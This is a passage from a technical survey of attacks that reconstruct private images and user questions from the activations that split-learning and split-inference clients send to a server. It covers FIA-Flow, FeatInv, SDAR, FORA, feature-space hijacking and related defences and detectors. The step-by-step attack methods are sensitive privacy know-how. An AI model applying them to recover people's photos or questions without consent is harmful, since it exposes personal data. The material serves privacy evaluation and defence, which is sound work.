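On small greyscale faces from FaceScrub, the white-box decoder reached a median SSIM of 0.65 at the last convolutional layer. It reconstructed 100 faces in 1.4 seconds, while He and colleagues' search took 992 seconds. The black-box decoder stayed above an SSIM of 0.8 up to the fourth layer, but its images from the last layer were unclear. Yin and colleagues split FaceScrub randomly by photograph, so the 530 celebrities very likely appeared in both the training and the test data. Faces of people not in the training data might be harder to reconstruct.

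### Conditioning a diffusion model on the activation

To produce a sharp picture, a decoder has to generate one of the images that match the activation, not an average of them. A diffusion model can do this if the activation guides it as it removes noise. In DRAG, the guidance comes from a gradient through the client part of the network. A conditional diffusion model instead trains on pairs of activations and images to use the activation as an extra input, so it needs neither the client part's weights nor a gradient through it during the attack.

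Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, built a decoder from a version of Stable Diffusion that generates 256 × 256 pixel images. They left its weights unchanged and attached a ControlNet, a trainable copy of some of its blocks that takes in the activation and adds corrections to the original blocks' outputs. For ResNet-50, they stretched the 7 × 7 grid of the last convolutional layer to 32 × 32 and used a small convolutional network to convert its 2,048 channels to the 320 that the diffusion model expects. The layers that add the corrections are initialized to zero, so the model can already generate images when training begins.

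Training for three passes over the full ImageNet training set took 45 to 60 hours on two L40 graphics processors. Generating 10,000 images took about 12 hours on one L40, or roughly 4 seconds per image.

Neukirch and colleagues wanted to understand networks, so they aimed for a realistic image that the network represents in the same way as the original, rather than an exact copy. When they reconstructed images from SwinV2's activations, SwinV2 gave the reconstruction and the original the same top label 81% of the time. ResNet-50, which was not used to produce those images, gave both the same top label 77% of the time, so the reconstructions contain the objects rather than patterns that only SwinV2 can detect. For images reconstructed from ResNet-50's own activations, the labels matched 63% of the time, and the colours and textures were often wrong.

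*Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) also uses diffusion models and considers adding information from text prompts or neighbouring video frames. The frames are more worrying because a camera sends many activations of nearly the same scene, while an attacker would rarely have an accurate description of a private picture.

### FIA-Flow and small sets of pairs

FIA-Flow, the attack in *What Your Features Reveal*, needs far fewer training pairs than FeatInv. It relies on Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and turns latents back into pictures. The attacker trains two networks, one after the other.

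The alignment network converts the activation into a rough latent, *z*<sub>s</sub>. It first rearranges some channels into extra positions, which gives a finer grid, and then combines information from several scales. Training minimises both the squared distance between *z*<sub>s</sub> and the photograph's true latent, *z*<sub>x</sub>, and the absolute pixel error after decompression. Decompressing *z*<sub>s</sub> directly gives a blurred picture.

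The second network corrects the rough latent by flow matching, a method that learns to move points from one distribution to another. For each pair, the attacker draws a straight line from *z*<sub>s</sub> to *z*<sub>x</sub> and picks a random point on it,

*z*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − *t*)*z*<sub>s</sub> + *t z*<sub>x</sub>, with *t* between 0 and 1.

The network learns to predict the velocity along the line, *z*<sub>x</sub> − *z*<sub>s</sub>, from *z*<sub>t</sub> and *t*. To invert a new activation, the attacker computes *z*<sub>s</sub>, adds the predicted velocity in a single step and decompresses the result. The network starts as Stable Diffusion 2.1, and training changes only a small set of added weights. The training loss also includes an LPIPS penalty on the final picture, which probably accounts for much of the sharpness, since a single step trained on squared error alone would again tend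 towards an average.

The main experiments used 4,096 pairs from ImageNet and 1,000 test images. To test how few pairs the attack needs, the researchers repeated it on the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, where reconstruction is hardest. *What Your Features Reveal* reports these results. "Right label" is the share of reconstructions that a ResNet-50 classified correctly.

| Pairs | PSNR | LPIPS | Right label |
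|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20.3 dB | 0.397 | 36.8% |
| 1,024 | 20.0 dB | 0.432 | 27.7% |
| 256 | 19.5 dB | 0.411 | 31.1% |
| 128 | 19.0 dB | 0.442 | 27.7% |
| 4,096, alignment network only | 20.4 dB | 0.643 | 4.4% |

Using 32 times fewer pairs lowered the PSNR by 1.3 dB. The attack with 256 pairs did better than the one with 1,024 on two of the three measures, so differences of a few points are probably due to chance. The last row shows how much of the recognisable content depended on the second network, although the PSNR was slightly higher without it.

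So few pairs are enough because Stable Diffusion already contains most of the information about photographs that the attack needs. Anyone can download the rest of the attack, so an outsider who obtained 128 known pairs could pose a greater risk than a company might expect. The test does not establish how well 128 pairs would work for faces, where small errors change the identity.

FIA-Flow did much better at earlier cuts. At three earlier points in ResNet-50, its PSNR was 30.0, 29.7 and 26.3 dB, and about 70% of the reconstructions received the right label. It also worked on photographs from COCO, a dataset it had not been trained on. In reconstructions from the earliest cut, an object detector found 69% of the original objects in about the right places, compared with 24% in reconstructions from the last layer.

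The share of reconstructions judged to match their originals depends heavily on which vision-language model judges them. At the last layer, GPT-4o-mini found the same objects in the reconstruction and the original for 18% of images, while Qwen2-VL did so for 66%. Both ranked FIA-Flow first among the attacks. Such scores can therefore help compare attacks, but neither percentage is a reliable measure of how many images leak.

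### Predicting what the activation leaves uncertain

FeatInv starts from noise unrelated to the activation. FIA-Flow starts from one predicted point and does not use the activation again. Perera and colleagues object to both designs. They argue that a good starting point should reflect the range of plausible images, which differs between activations and between parts of a picture. Their method first estimates this range and then uses the activation again at every later step.

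The method works on Stable Diffusion's latents. For a 512 × 512 pixel image, the latent is a 64 × 64 grid with 4 numbers at each position, or 16,384 in all. The attacker trains three networks.

The first network, *μ*, learns to predict a photograph's latent *z*<sub>1</sub> from its activation *z* by minimising ‖*μ*(*z*) − *z*<sub>1</sub>‖². As when predicting pixels, the best prediction is the mean latent of all images that share the activation.

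**The covariance.** The second network predicts how the latents of those images spread around the average. This includes how nearby values vary together. If the activation leaves the course of an edge uncertain, for example, moving the edge changes a whole line of values at once. A complete covariance matrix *Σ* for 16,384 numbers would have about 134 million distinct entries. Perera and colleagues write it as *Σ* = *AA*<sup>T</sup>, where *A* is zero above its diagonal, and link each value only to values at its own position and at the 12 preceding positions in a 5 × 5 window. That leaves roughly 800,000 entries to predict. With *r* = *z*<sub>1</sub> − *μ*(*z*) as the error of the mean, training minimises

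½‖*A*<sup>−1</sup>*r*‖² + Σ<sub>k</sub> log *A*<sub>kk</sub>.

The first term is large if the predicted spread is too small for the actual errors. The second term grows with the spread, so the network cannot minimize the loss by always predicting a very large spread.

**The velocity.** The third network moves a random draw from this distribution to the latent of a realistic image. Training uses flow matching along the line from the draw, *z*<sub>0</sub>, to the true latent, *z*<sub>1</sub>. The network predicts *z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>0</sub> from the current point, the time *t*, the activation and a map of the predicted uncertainty. It starts as Stable Diffusion 2.1, with new layers that bring in the activation position by position. If *u* is one of the network's internal grids, such a layer changes it to

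*u* + *γ* ⊙ *u* + *β*,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A small network computes the grids *γ* and *β* from the activation. Both are zero at first, so these layers initially change nothing.

To invert a new activation, the attacker then takes these steps:

1. Compute the mean *μ* and the factor *A*.
2. Draw a list of standard normal random numbers *ε* and set *z*<sub>0</sub> = *μ* + *Aε*.
3. Follow the predicted velocity from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1, with 20 evaluations of the network.
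4. Decompress the final latent into a picture.

A latent with a single number shows why the last stage needs several steps. Suppose two images fit the activation equally well, with latents −1 and +1. The predicted mean is 0 and the spread is 1. At *t* = 0, the draw is independent of the right answer, so the best prediction of the velocity points to the mean. A single full step would land on 0, a blend of the two images. After a short step, a point above 0 is more likely to be moving toward +1, and the predicted velocity begins to point there. Draws above 0 end at +1 and draws below 0 end at −1, so the attacker gets one of the two images, each half the time, instead of a blend.

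### Results on five networks

Perera and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers (ConvNeXt and Swin), a network trained on images without labels (DINOv3) and two trained on images paired with text (SigLIP 2 and PE-Spatial). They used 68,410 ImageNet images for training and 4,474 for testing, all at 512 × 512 pixels. They rebuilt the earlier attacks, trained them on the same data, and improved FIA-Flow by training all of its Stable Diffusion weights. DO and DB are plain decoders from *Unlocking Visual Secrets*. All columns except the first show LPIPS (lower is better).

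| Method | PSNR, ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt | Swin | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | PE-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO | 20.85 dB | 0.648 | 0.638 | 0.678 | 0.674 | 0.637 |
| DB | 20.81 dB | 0.654 | 0.631 | 0.677 | 0.683 | 0.643 |
| FeatInv | 15.17 dB | 0.346 | 0.301 | 0.375 | 0.391 | 0.306 |
| FIA-Flow, 1 step | 21.86 dB | 0.201 | 0.181 | 0.218 | 0.213 | 0.176 |
| FIA-Flow, 5 steps | 21.20 dB | 0.186 | 0.168 | 0.207 | 0.199 | 0.163 |
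| Perera and colleagues | 20.78 dB | 0.171 | 0.159 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.154 |

The largest improvement came from using a pretrained generator at all. The new method's lead over FIA-Flow was consistent but modest, and on SigLIP 2 it almost disappeared when FIA-Flow used five steps. On Swin, FIA-Flow's reconstructions also produced activations slightly closer to the originals than the new method's did. FeatInv's low PSNR is unsurprising because Neukirch and colleagues did not aim for exact copies.

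The new method took about half as long to train as FIA-Flow, because FIA-Flow has to decompress images during training to compute its LPIPS penalty. To reconstruct an image in one step, an attacker can train a second velocity network on the first one's outputs. On ConvNeXt, this raised total training time from 56 to 111 hours on an A100 and gave a one-step LPIPS of 0.184.

Perera and colleagues also changed parts of the method one at a time on ConvNeXt. Starting from unrelated noise instead of the predicted distribution raised LPIPS from 0.171 to 0.197, and removing the activation from the velocity network raised it to 0.212. The detailed covariance mattered much less, since keeping the predicted mean but using the same amount of independent noise everywhere raised LPIPS only to 0.175.

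### Why PSNR and LPIPS disagree

FIA-Flow had the higher PSNR on all five networks, while Perera and colleagues' method had the lower (better) LPIPS. Varying the number of steps in Perera and colleagues' method shows why more clearly than comparing the two methods, because the trained networks stay the same. With one step, its PSNR on ConvNeXt was 21.87 dB, as high as FIA-Flow's, but its LPIPS was 0.421. With 20 evaluations, PSNR fell to 20.78 dB and LPIPS improved to 0.171. This is the perception-distortion trade-off within a single method. One step produces approximately the average image, while further steps add specific details, such as individual hairs or leaves. Many of these details are slightly misplaced, which increases the squared error by about 28%, but the texture looks right, which improves LPIPS.

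PSNR and the one-step output are more useful for judging which pixel values an attacker can recover accurately, while LPIPS comes closer to what a viewer would recognise. LPIPS does not measure identity, however, and none of the tests of FeatInv, FIA-Flow or the new method included a face recogniser. A score of 0.171 on ImageNet therefore does not establish that an attacker could re-identify a person from the reconstruction.

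### Altered activations

Perera and colleagues repeated the comparison on ConvNeXt activations that the client had altered before sending. The client either removed channels with DISCO, which lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points, or compressed the activations with JPEG at a very low quality setting, which lowered it by 0.8 points. They trained every decoder from scratch on the altered activations.

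| Activations | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | LPIPS of FIA-Flow, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.8 dB | 0.171 | 4.2 | 0.201 |
| DISCO | 18.7 dB | 0.227 | 5.6 | 0.260 |
| JPEG | 16.8 dB | 0.353 | 10.3 | 0.364 |

Heavy compression hindered the attack more than the purpose-built defence did, and it reduced accuracy less. Perera and colleagues tested only one setting of each, so their results don't establish a general ranking. The low FID values don't show that the reconstructions are accurate, because images with invented details also look like photographs.

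*What Your Features Reveal* reports that FIA-Flow was similarly resistant to defences at an early cut of ResNet-50. Its PSNR fell from 30.0 to 27.7 dB when the client combined NoPeek with added noise, and to 26.8 dB with DISCO. In a separate test, the paper applied a decoder trained on clean activations to noisy ones, as an attacker unaware of the noise would. With a noise variance of 0.3, PSNR fell to 25.9 dB, but ResNet-50 still labelled 59% of the reconstructions correctly.

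### Images and questions from split vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. An image network turns the picture into tokens, a small connecting network converts these into the format of word tokens, and a language model processes them together with the user's question. A phone could run the first part, including many of the language model's layers, and send the output to a server that runs the rest. The picture would have passed through dozens of layers by then, but that may not be enough to hide it.

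In *Inverting the Hidden*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked two such models, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, each split about two-thirds of the way through the language model. Their attacker knows the weights of the client's part, which is realistic because both models are public. The tokens keep their order, so the attacker can tell which came from the image and which from the question.

The attacker reconstructs the picture with a decoder that reverses the chain in three stages, from the language model's output to the connecting network's output, then to image features and finally to pixels. The decoder is trained to minimize the squared error of the final image. A small transformer reconstructs the question by predicting every word token in one pass. The attacker then uses the client part's weights to refine both results. It adjusts the image with 100 steps of gradient descent, limited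 to small changes. For each uncertain word token, it tries eight candidates and keeps the one whose activation matches best.

The reconstructions averaged 19.2 dB for both models on faces from CelebA, and 17.4 dB for Qwen and 16.6 dB for LLaVA on varied everyday scenes. Text was far easier to recover. Across three datasets, the attack recovered 99.5% of word tokens and reproduced 95.7% of texts exactly. If a user asked a medical question about a photograph, the attack would therefore recover almost all of the question, even if the reconstructed photograph was blurred.

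Moving the cut deeper reduced leakage only a little. For Qwen, PSNR on CelebA fell from 21.7 dB after the first layer of the language model to 17.7 dB after the last, and token accuracy on a text dataset fell from 100% to 91%. Jin and colleagues report that a classifier identified ten facial attributes in the last layer's reconstructions with 84% accuracy, compared with 94% on the original photographs. However, always guessing the more common answer would score roughly 80%, because few people in CelebA wear hats or have moustaches. Their more convincing evidence is that linear classifiers applied directly to the activations reached a balanced accuracy of 77% at the last layer, where guessing would give 50%.

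Refining the image was another case in which matching the activations more closely barely improved the reconstruction. For Qwen, it reduced the distance between activations by 61% but improved the PSNR along edges by only 0.17 dB. An attacker without the weights could therefore skip this step with little loss in image quality. Refining the text mattered more, since exact recovery fell from 95.7% to 73.3% without it.

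Jin and colleagues also prove that image content is locally recoverable if changing it, for example by adding glasses, shifts the activation in a way that changes in lighting or contrast cannot cancel. This condition held in all 2,800 of their measurements, but it is easy to meet because exact cancellation would be unlikely with so few directions of change in such a large activation space. The successful attack is better evidence that the content leaks.

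### Choosing a decoder

The right decoder depends on the form of the activation, on what the attacker has and on what the evaluator wants to learn.

| Activation | Data held | Purpose | Suitable decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of positions | Thousands of pairs | Find out what the activation determines, with little invented detail | Convolutional decoder with squared error |
| Grid of positions | Activations and many queries, but no photographs | Test an attacker without auxiliary images | Yin and colleagues' decoder |
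| Grid of positions | 128 to 4,096 pairs | Test a small attack budget | FIA-Flow |
| Grid of positions | Tens of thousands of pairs | Get the most realistic picture that still resembles the original | Perera and colleagues' method |
| Last grid before pooling | About a million pairs | See which images the network treats as alike | FeatInv |
| Fully connected layer or class scores | A large image collection | Recover colours and rough outlines | Fully connected layers followed by transposed convolutions |
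| Tokens inside a vision-language model | Tens of thousands of images and questions | Recover both the picture and the text | Jin and colleagues' attack |

When tokens are shuffled or sparse masks are applied, an attacker needs a decoder trained on activations altered in the same way. In vertical federated learning, an attacker can obtain training pairs by corrupting records.

For a privacy test, it makes sense to run a plain decoder alongside a generative one. A detail that appears in both images probably comes from the activation, but the generator may have added any detail that appears only in its own image. Generating several images from the same activation also exposes these additions, as repeated searches do. FIA-Flow produces only one image per activation, so it does not allow this second check.

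### Inversion as a service, and its limits

Perera and colleagues see their method as a useful tool as well as an attack. It would let a person view the scene behind an alert, and let an operator add new analyses without changing the device. A camera might send activations intended for a detector, and the server could rebuild the picture and run any other vision model on it. On ConvNeXt, CLIP's labels matched for 81% of the pictures, and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, scored 66% measured against its own output on the originals.

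The argument is sound where the people in the picture have consented, but it weakens the usual case for split inference. Sending activations does not restrict the server to one task if it can run any vision model on a rebuilt picture. The service could also mislead a guard who checks an alert, because the rebuilt picture is only one of many plausible ones and the face in it may be partly invented. Mislabeling one picture in five may be tolerable for counting vehicles but not for accusing someone.

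The method also assumes that the activation shares the image's layout, so that each position in the grid describes the matching part of the picture. This holds for the convolutional networks and vision transformers in the tests, but not for a fully connected layer or an average over all positions. When Neukirch and colleagues averaged SwinV2's activation over its positions before training the decoder, the share of reconstructions with the same top label fell from 81% to 23%. That is still far above chance with 1,000 possible labels. Dosovitskiy and Brox also recovered colours and rough positions from fully connected layers, using a decoder that did not assume a shared layout.

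## Reconstruction when the client part is unknown or still training

Training a decoder requires matching pairs of images and activations, and a search requires the client part's weights. The server in split learning usually has neither, because the client chooses every input and keeps its weights on its own device, where they change after each batch. But the server runs the layers that the client part is being trained to work with, and it controls the gradients used in that training.

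### Building a substitute

An attacker who does not know the client part can train a substitute network that behaves like it and then invert the substitute. He et al. introduced this idea with their query-free attack on split inference, which runs their white-box search on the substitute and does not require knowing the client part's architecture. The attack works best when the client runs a single convolutional layer.

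One way to train a substitute, *f̂*, is to connect it to the server part. The attacker takes labelled auxiliary photographs (*x*′, *y*′), keeps the server part's weights fixed, and adjusts the substitute to minimise the task error

*L*(*f*<sub>s</sub>(*f̂*(*x*′)), *y*′).

The server part produces correct outputs only for activations like the client's, so the substitute has to learn to produce similar ones. PCAT, Gao and Zhang's 2023 attack on split learning, works this way. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that PCAT trains the substitute alongside the real client part so that both follow the same course of learning.

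A substitute for the client part can work well with the server part and still lead to wrong reconstructions. Suppose the client part sends the brightness of the left and right halves of a picture, (0.2, 0.6), and the server part adds the two numbers. A substitute that sends them in the opposite order also gives a sum of 0.8, so its task error is just as low. But a decoder trained on this substitute would swap the two halves of every victim's picture. Real networks allow many more mismatches of this kind, and the later attacks differ mainly in how they try to rule them out.

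### UnSplit

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022), in *UnSplit*, assume that the server knows the client part's architecture but has no images. This could happen if a researcher designs the network and hospitals supply the data. The server starts with random weights and a blank image, then alternates between two steps:

1. keep the weights fixed and adjust the image *x̂* to minimise ‖*f̂*(*x̂*) − *z*‖² + *λ* TV(*x̂*);
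2. keep the image fixed and adjust the weights of *f̂* to minimise ‖*f̂*(*x̂*) − *z*‖².

Total variation (TV) is the smoothness prior from the basic search. Erdoğan and colleagues found that adjusting the image and the weights at the same time often failed. Reconstructing each image took one to five minutes on a personal computer.

The evidence for UnSplit is weak beyond very shallow cuts. On CIFAR-10, its mean squared error was 0.051 with one layer on the client and between 0.065 and 0.111 with two to six layers. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an attacker who ignored the activation and always guessed the dataset's average colour would have an error of about 0.063. The black-box attack by He and colleagues needed only 12 to 42 queries, depending on the dataset, to match UnSplit after the first layer. UnSplit beat their query-free attack, but neither attacker had any images in that comparison,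 and the query-free attack depends on them. Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024), in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, later ran UnSplit's published code and got good reconstructions only when the client part had a single layer.

UnSplit was better at copying the network. On handwritten digits, its substitute for a one-layer client part reached 97.5% accuracy when connected to the server part, compared with 98% for the original. Erdoğan and colleagues also showed that keeping only the last layer on the client does not protect the labels. The server can compute the gradient that each possible label would produce and choose the label whose gradient is closest to the one it receives. This method identified every label correctly.

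### Hijacking the client part

In split learning, the client updates its weights using whatever gradient the server sends, even if the server is dishonest. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, used this to build the feature-space hijacking attack, which turns the client part into an encoder that the server can invert. The server needs unlabelled images of the same general kind as the client's, but it doesn't need to know the task or the client part's architecture.

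The server trains an encoder *e*, which turns an image into an array the size of the activation, and a decoder *g*, which turns the array back into an image. It also trains a discriminator *D*, which estimates the probability that an activation came from the encoder and not from the client. For each batch that the client sends, the server does the following:

1. Adjust *e* and *g* to minimise ‖*g*(*e*(*x*′)) − *x*′‖² on auxiliary images.
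2. Adjust *D* to minimise log(1 − *D*(*e*(*x*′))) + log *D*(*f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*)), so that it tells the two sources apart.
3. Send the client the gradient of log(1 − *D*(*f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*))), which trains the client part to fool *D*.

Once the discriminator can no longer tell the difference, the server applies *g* to the client's activations. Pasquini and colleagues used the Wasserstein loss, a variant of these losses that makes training more stable.

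They attacked a residual network cut at four depths. Reconstructing digits and clothing (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) took about 1,000 batches, characters from many alphabets (Omniglot) took 2,000, and CelebA faces took 3,000. The final error was almost the same at all four depths, although deeper client parts took longer to hijack. A deeper cut gives little protection here because the server controls what information the extra layers preserve.

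The auxiliary images did not have to match the client's closely. Using UTKFace to attack CelebA worked almost as well as using other CelebA photographs. When CelebA was used to attack UTKFace, the attack reconstructed infants and greyscale pictures, which CelebA lacks. When Pasquini and colleagues removed one digit at a time from the auxiliary MNIST images, the error on the missing digit rose only slightly, except when that digit was zero.

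Keeping the labels on the client does not prevent hijacking, because the server can ignore the gradient that the client sends back from its last layers. The server can also prolong training until its reconstructions are good enough, since clients usually rely on the server to report how well the network performs.

To infer an attribute, the server replaces the decoder with a linear classifier and trains the encoder and classifier together on labelled auxiliary photographs. The hijacked client part then learns to produce activations that a linear classifier can separate by attribute. Pasquini and colleagues inferred gender with over 90% accuracy for every combination of CelebA and UTKFace, using fewer batches than reconstruction needed. That accuracy is unremarkable because gender is easy to infer from many ordinary networks. The greater danger is that the server can choose an attribute unrelated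 to the task and train the client part to reveal it.

A dishonest client can attack the other clients too. Pasquini and colleagues had one client use the shared network to train a generator to produce typical images of a class that only other clients held. The client scaled its gradients down by a factor of 100,000 before sending them, so the server part barely changed, and scaled the returned gradients back up. With ten honest clients, this produced recognisable digits and faces. The images are typical of a class rather than copies of particular photographs, but in a face-recognition task each class is one person.

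### FORA

In a hijacking attack, the server trains the client part to imitate the server's own encoder. FORA, introduced by Xu, Yang and colleagues in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), instead trains a substitute on the server to imitate the client part, so the server can follow the protocol exactly. FORA needs unlabelled auxiliary images but no knowledge of the client part's architecture.

During training, the server adjusts the substitute to minimise

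log(1 − *D*(*f̂*(*x*′))) + ‖mean *φ*(*f̂*(*x*′)) − mean *φ*(*f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*))‖.

The discriminator *D* learns to recognise the client's real activations, and the first term rewards the substitute for producing activations that *D* mistakes for the client's. The second term, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the average values of many non-linear features *φ* across the two sets of activations. When training ends, the server trains an ordinary decoder on the substitute's activations and applies it to the final activations it saved from the client.

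Xu and colleagues tested FORA on a MobileNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA. As auxiliary data, they used 5,000 images from CINIC-10, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR-10, and 10,000 faces from FFHQ. The table gives PSNR in dB at four increasingly deep cuts.

| Client's data | Attack | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | UnSplit | 11.0 | 10.5 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
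| CIFAR-10 | PCAT | 22.1 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | FORA | 25.9 | 22.2 | 18.9 | 10.5 |
| CelebA | UnSplit | 9.3 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| CelebA | PCAT | 13.5 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 10.6 |
| CelebA | FORA | 17.7 | 17.1 | 14.2 | 13.0 |

FORA did better than PCAT at nearly every cut, even though PCAT had 5% of the client's own CIFAR-10 images and 10% of its CelebA images. FORA failed at the deepest CIFAR-10 cut, where its SSIM was only 0.03. UnSplit scored below 12 dB at every CIFAR-10 cut, while a plain picture in the dataset's average colour would score about 12 dB.

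The choice of auxiliary data made a large difference for faces. At the second cut, FORA's PSNR on CelebA rose from 17.1 to 21.6 dB when the server had other CelebA photographs instead of FFHQ. The equivalent change for CIFAR-10 added only 0.6 dB. Xu and colleagues suggest that face networks are more sensitive to how the pictures in a dataset are cropped and aligned. The number of auxiliary images mattered less, and 1,000 were enough to recover the outlines and most of the details of CIFAR-10 images.

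### SDAR

FORA does not use the server part, which has also learned from the client's images. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents SDAR, which uses both the server part and a discriminator. SDAR therefore needs labelled auxiliary images whose classes are among the client's.

Zhu and colleagues first trained a substitute for the client part through the server part alone. The substitute classified the auxiliary images about as well as the real client part classified the client's images, and the decoder reconstructed the auxiliary images accurately. But the decoder failed on the client's activations, because the substitute had learned a different representation that the server part could still classify, as in the example of the swapped halves.

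They then added a discriminator to each loss. The substitute minimises

*L*(*f*<sub>s</sub>(*f̂*(*x*′)), *y*′) − *λ*<sub>1</sub> log *D*<sub>1</sub>(*f̂*(*x*′)),

and the decoder minimises

‖*g*(*f̂*(*x*′)) − *x*′‖² − *λ*<sub>2</sub> log *D*<sub>2</sub>(*g*(*z*)).

*D*<sub>1</sub> learns to distinguish the client's activations from the substitute's, and *D*<sub>2</sub> learns to distinguish real auxiliary images from reconstructions of the client's. In most experiments, *λ*<sub>1</sub> was 0.02 and *λ*<sub>2</sub> was 0.00001. The decoder and both discriminators also receive the class labels.

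The main tests used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with half the dataset on the client and half on the server. The split level is the number of building blocks in the client part. At level 7, the client runs 15 of the 20 layers. The table shows mean squared error on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Split level | PCAT | SDAR | SDAR, architecture unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0237 | 0.0084 | 0.0103 |
| 5 | 0.0337 | 0.0118 | 0.0143 |
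| 6 | 0.0382 | 0.0140 | 0.0165 |
| 7 | 0.0568 | 0.0212 | 0.0258 |

At level 7, PCAT was barely better than guessing the average colour, while SDAR's error was about a third of that baseline. Zhu and colleagues' headline result, an error below 0.025 at this level, holds for ResNet-20 but not for PlainNet-20, a similar network without shortcuts between layers, where the error was 0.0350. Nearly all the improvement came from *D*<sub>1</sub>. Removing it raised the error on ResNet-20 to 0.0579, while removing *D*<sub>2</sub> raised it only to 0.0234.

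The attack still worked, with an error of 0.0297, when the server had one-twentieth as many images as the client. It did somewhat worse when clients held different kinds of images. On Tiny ImageNet, the error rose from 0.0300 with one client to 0.0419 with ten clients that each held different classes.

For U-shaped split learning, the server also trains a substitute for the client's last layers. It randomly changes some of the auxiliary labels to keep this substitute from memorising them. On CIFAR-10, the image error stayed below 0.025 at level 7, and the server inferred about 98% of the client's private labels.

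SDAR is also much faster than UnSplit, which took nearly two hours for a single batch. Split learning with SDAR took 0.174 seconds per batch at level 7 on half of an A100, or about an hour for all 20,000 batches.

The tests of SDAR used small pictures of objects, and the auxiliary images came from the same dataset as the client's. FORA's results on CelebA suggest that a server with a different collection of faces might do noticeably worse. The SDAR tests also don't measure whether anyone could identify a person from the reconstructions.

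### What a client can notice

UnSplit, PCAT, FORA and SDAR all follow the protocol, so detection can work only against hijacking.

The obvious way for a client to detect hijacking is to check whether the network is learning its task. In the basic form of split learning, the server calculates the task error and can report a false value. In the U-shaped form, the client calculates the error itself, but Pasquini and colleagues point out that the server can train a second network to return convincing outputs while it hijacks the client part. Even so, a hijacked client part may learn the task more slowly. Zhu and colleagues found that the task error fell much faster under SDAR than under hijacking.

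Examining the gradients is a more promising approach, because they depend on the images' labels when the server is honest but not when it is hijacking the training. In SplitGuard, a detection method that Semenov and colleagues describe, the client occasionally sends batches with deliberately wrong labels. If the server is honest, the gradients for these batches should differ clearly from the usual ones. A counterattack called SplitSpy finds the images whose labels are least likely according to the server's classifier and leaves them out of the hijacking for that round.

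The SplitSpy team also built Gradients Scrutinizer, a detector that calculates a similarity score from the returned gradients and stops training if the score falls below a threshold. When Xu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, it missed FORA but caught the hijacking attack while the reconstructions were still poor. However, the hijacker made no attempt to evade the detector, and SplitGuard's history suggests that one who did might succeed. Shabbir and colleagues conclude that split learning still lacks robust ways to verify that training is honest.

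Even a perfect detector would only force the server to switch to a passive attack. *LightSplit* therefore assumes a server that follows the protocol and singles out SDAR as a critical risk.

### Can a dense layer make reconstruction impossible?

Semenov and colleagues argue that some client parts are safe from all of these attacks, even with a malicious server. In the simplest case, the client part is a single dense layer without an activation function. If each row of *X* is one image and *W* contains the weights, the activations are *Z* = *XW*. The argument has three further premises:

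- the client trains with ordinary gradient descent;
- the server does not know the starting weights;
- the server has no prior information about which images are likely.

Now take any orthogonal matrix *U*, which rotates or reflects the data without changing any distances. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way is one example. Because *UU*<sup>T</sup> is the identity matrix, changing the images to *XU* and the weights to *U*<sup>T</sup>*W* leaves the activations the same:

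(*XU*)(*U*<sup>T</sup>*W*) = *XW*.

They also stay the same throughout training. If the server sends back the gradient *G* and the step size is *γ*, the original weights become *W* − *γX*<sup>T</sup>*G*, and the changed weights become

*U*<sup>T</sup>*W* − *γ*(*XU*)<sup>T</sup>*G* = *U*<sup>T</sup>(*W* − *γX*<sup>T</sup>*G*).

The two sets of weights therefore still differ only by *U*<sup>T</sup>, and the next activations are identical again. This holds for any *G*, including a false one. The server receives the same activations whether the client has *X* or *XU*, so it cannot tell which is real. If the server knows the starting weights, the client can restore the ambiguity by first multiplying its images by a secret orthogonal matrix.

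The proof does not fully apply to Adam, the most common training method, because Adam scales each weight's step separately, so the activations no longer match exactly. It also does not cover convolutional layers. A convolutional filter uses only a small patch of its input at a time, so most entries in the equivalent weight matrix are zero, and multiplying by *U*<sup>T</sup> would generally make those entries nonzero. Semenov and colleagues suggest that earlier attacks succeeded because they targeted convolutional client parts.

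To test this, they ran UnSplit on client parts with and without dense layers. For CIFAR-10, they used MLP-Mixer, an image classifier built mostly from dense layers.

| Dataset | Client part | Image error | Activation error | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | dense | 0.27 | 0.00000003 | 98.4% |
| MNIST | convolutional | 0.05 | 0.02 | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | dense | 0.19 | 0.00004 | 88.3% |
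| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 0.37 | 0.04 | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MLP-Mixer | 1.398 | 0.000006 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 0.056 | 0.004 | 93.6% |

With dense layers, UnSplit matched the activations almost perfectly but produced unrecognisable images, as the argument predicts. On Fashion-MNIST, the dense client part gave a lower image error even though the reconstructions looked worse, which Semenov and colleagues attribute to the background pixels. The hijacking attack also failed on dense client parts for digits and clothing. The client part learned to map every kind of image to activations that represented only one or a few classes.

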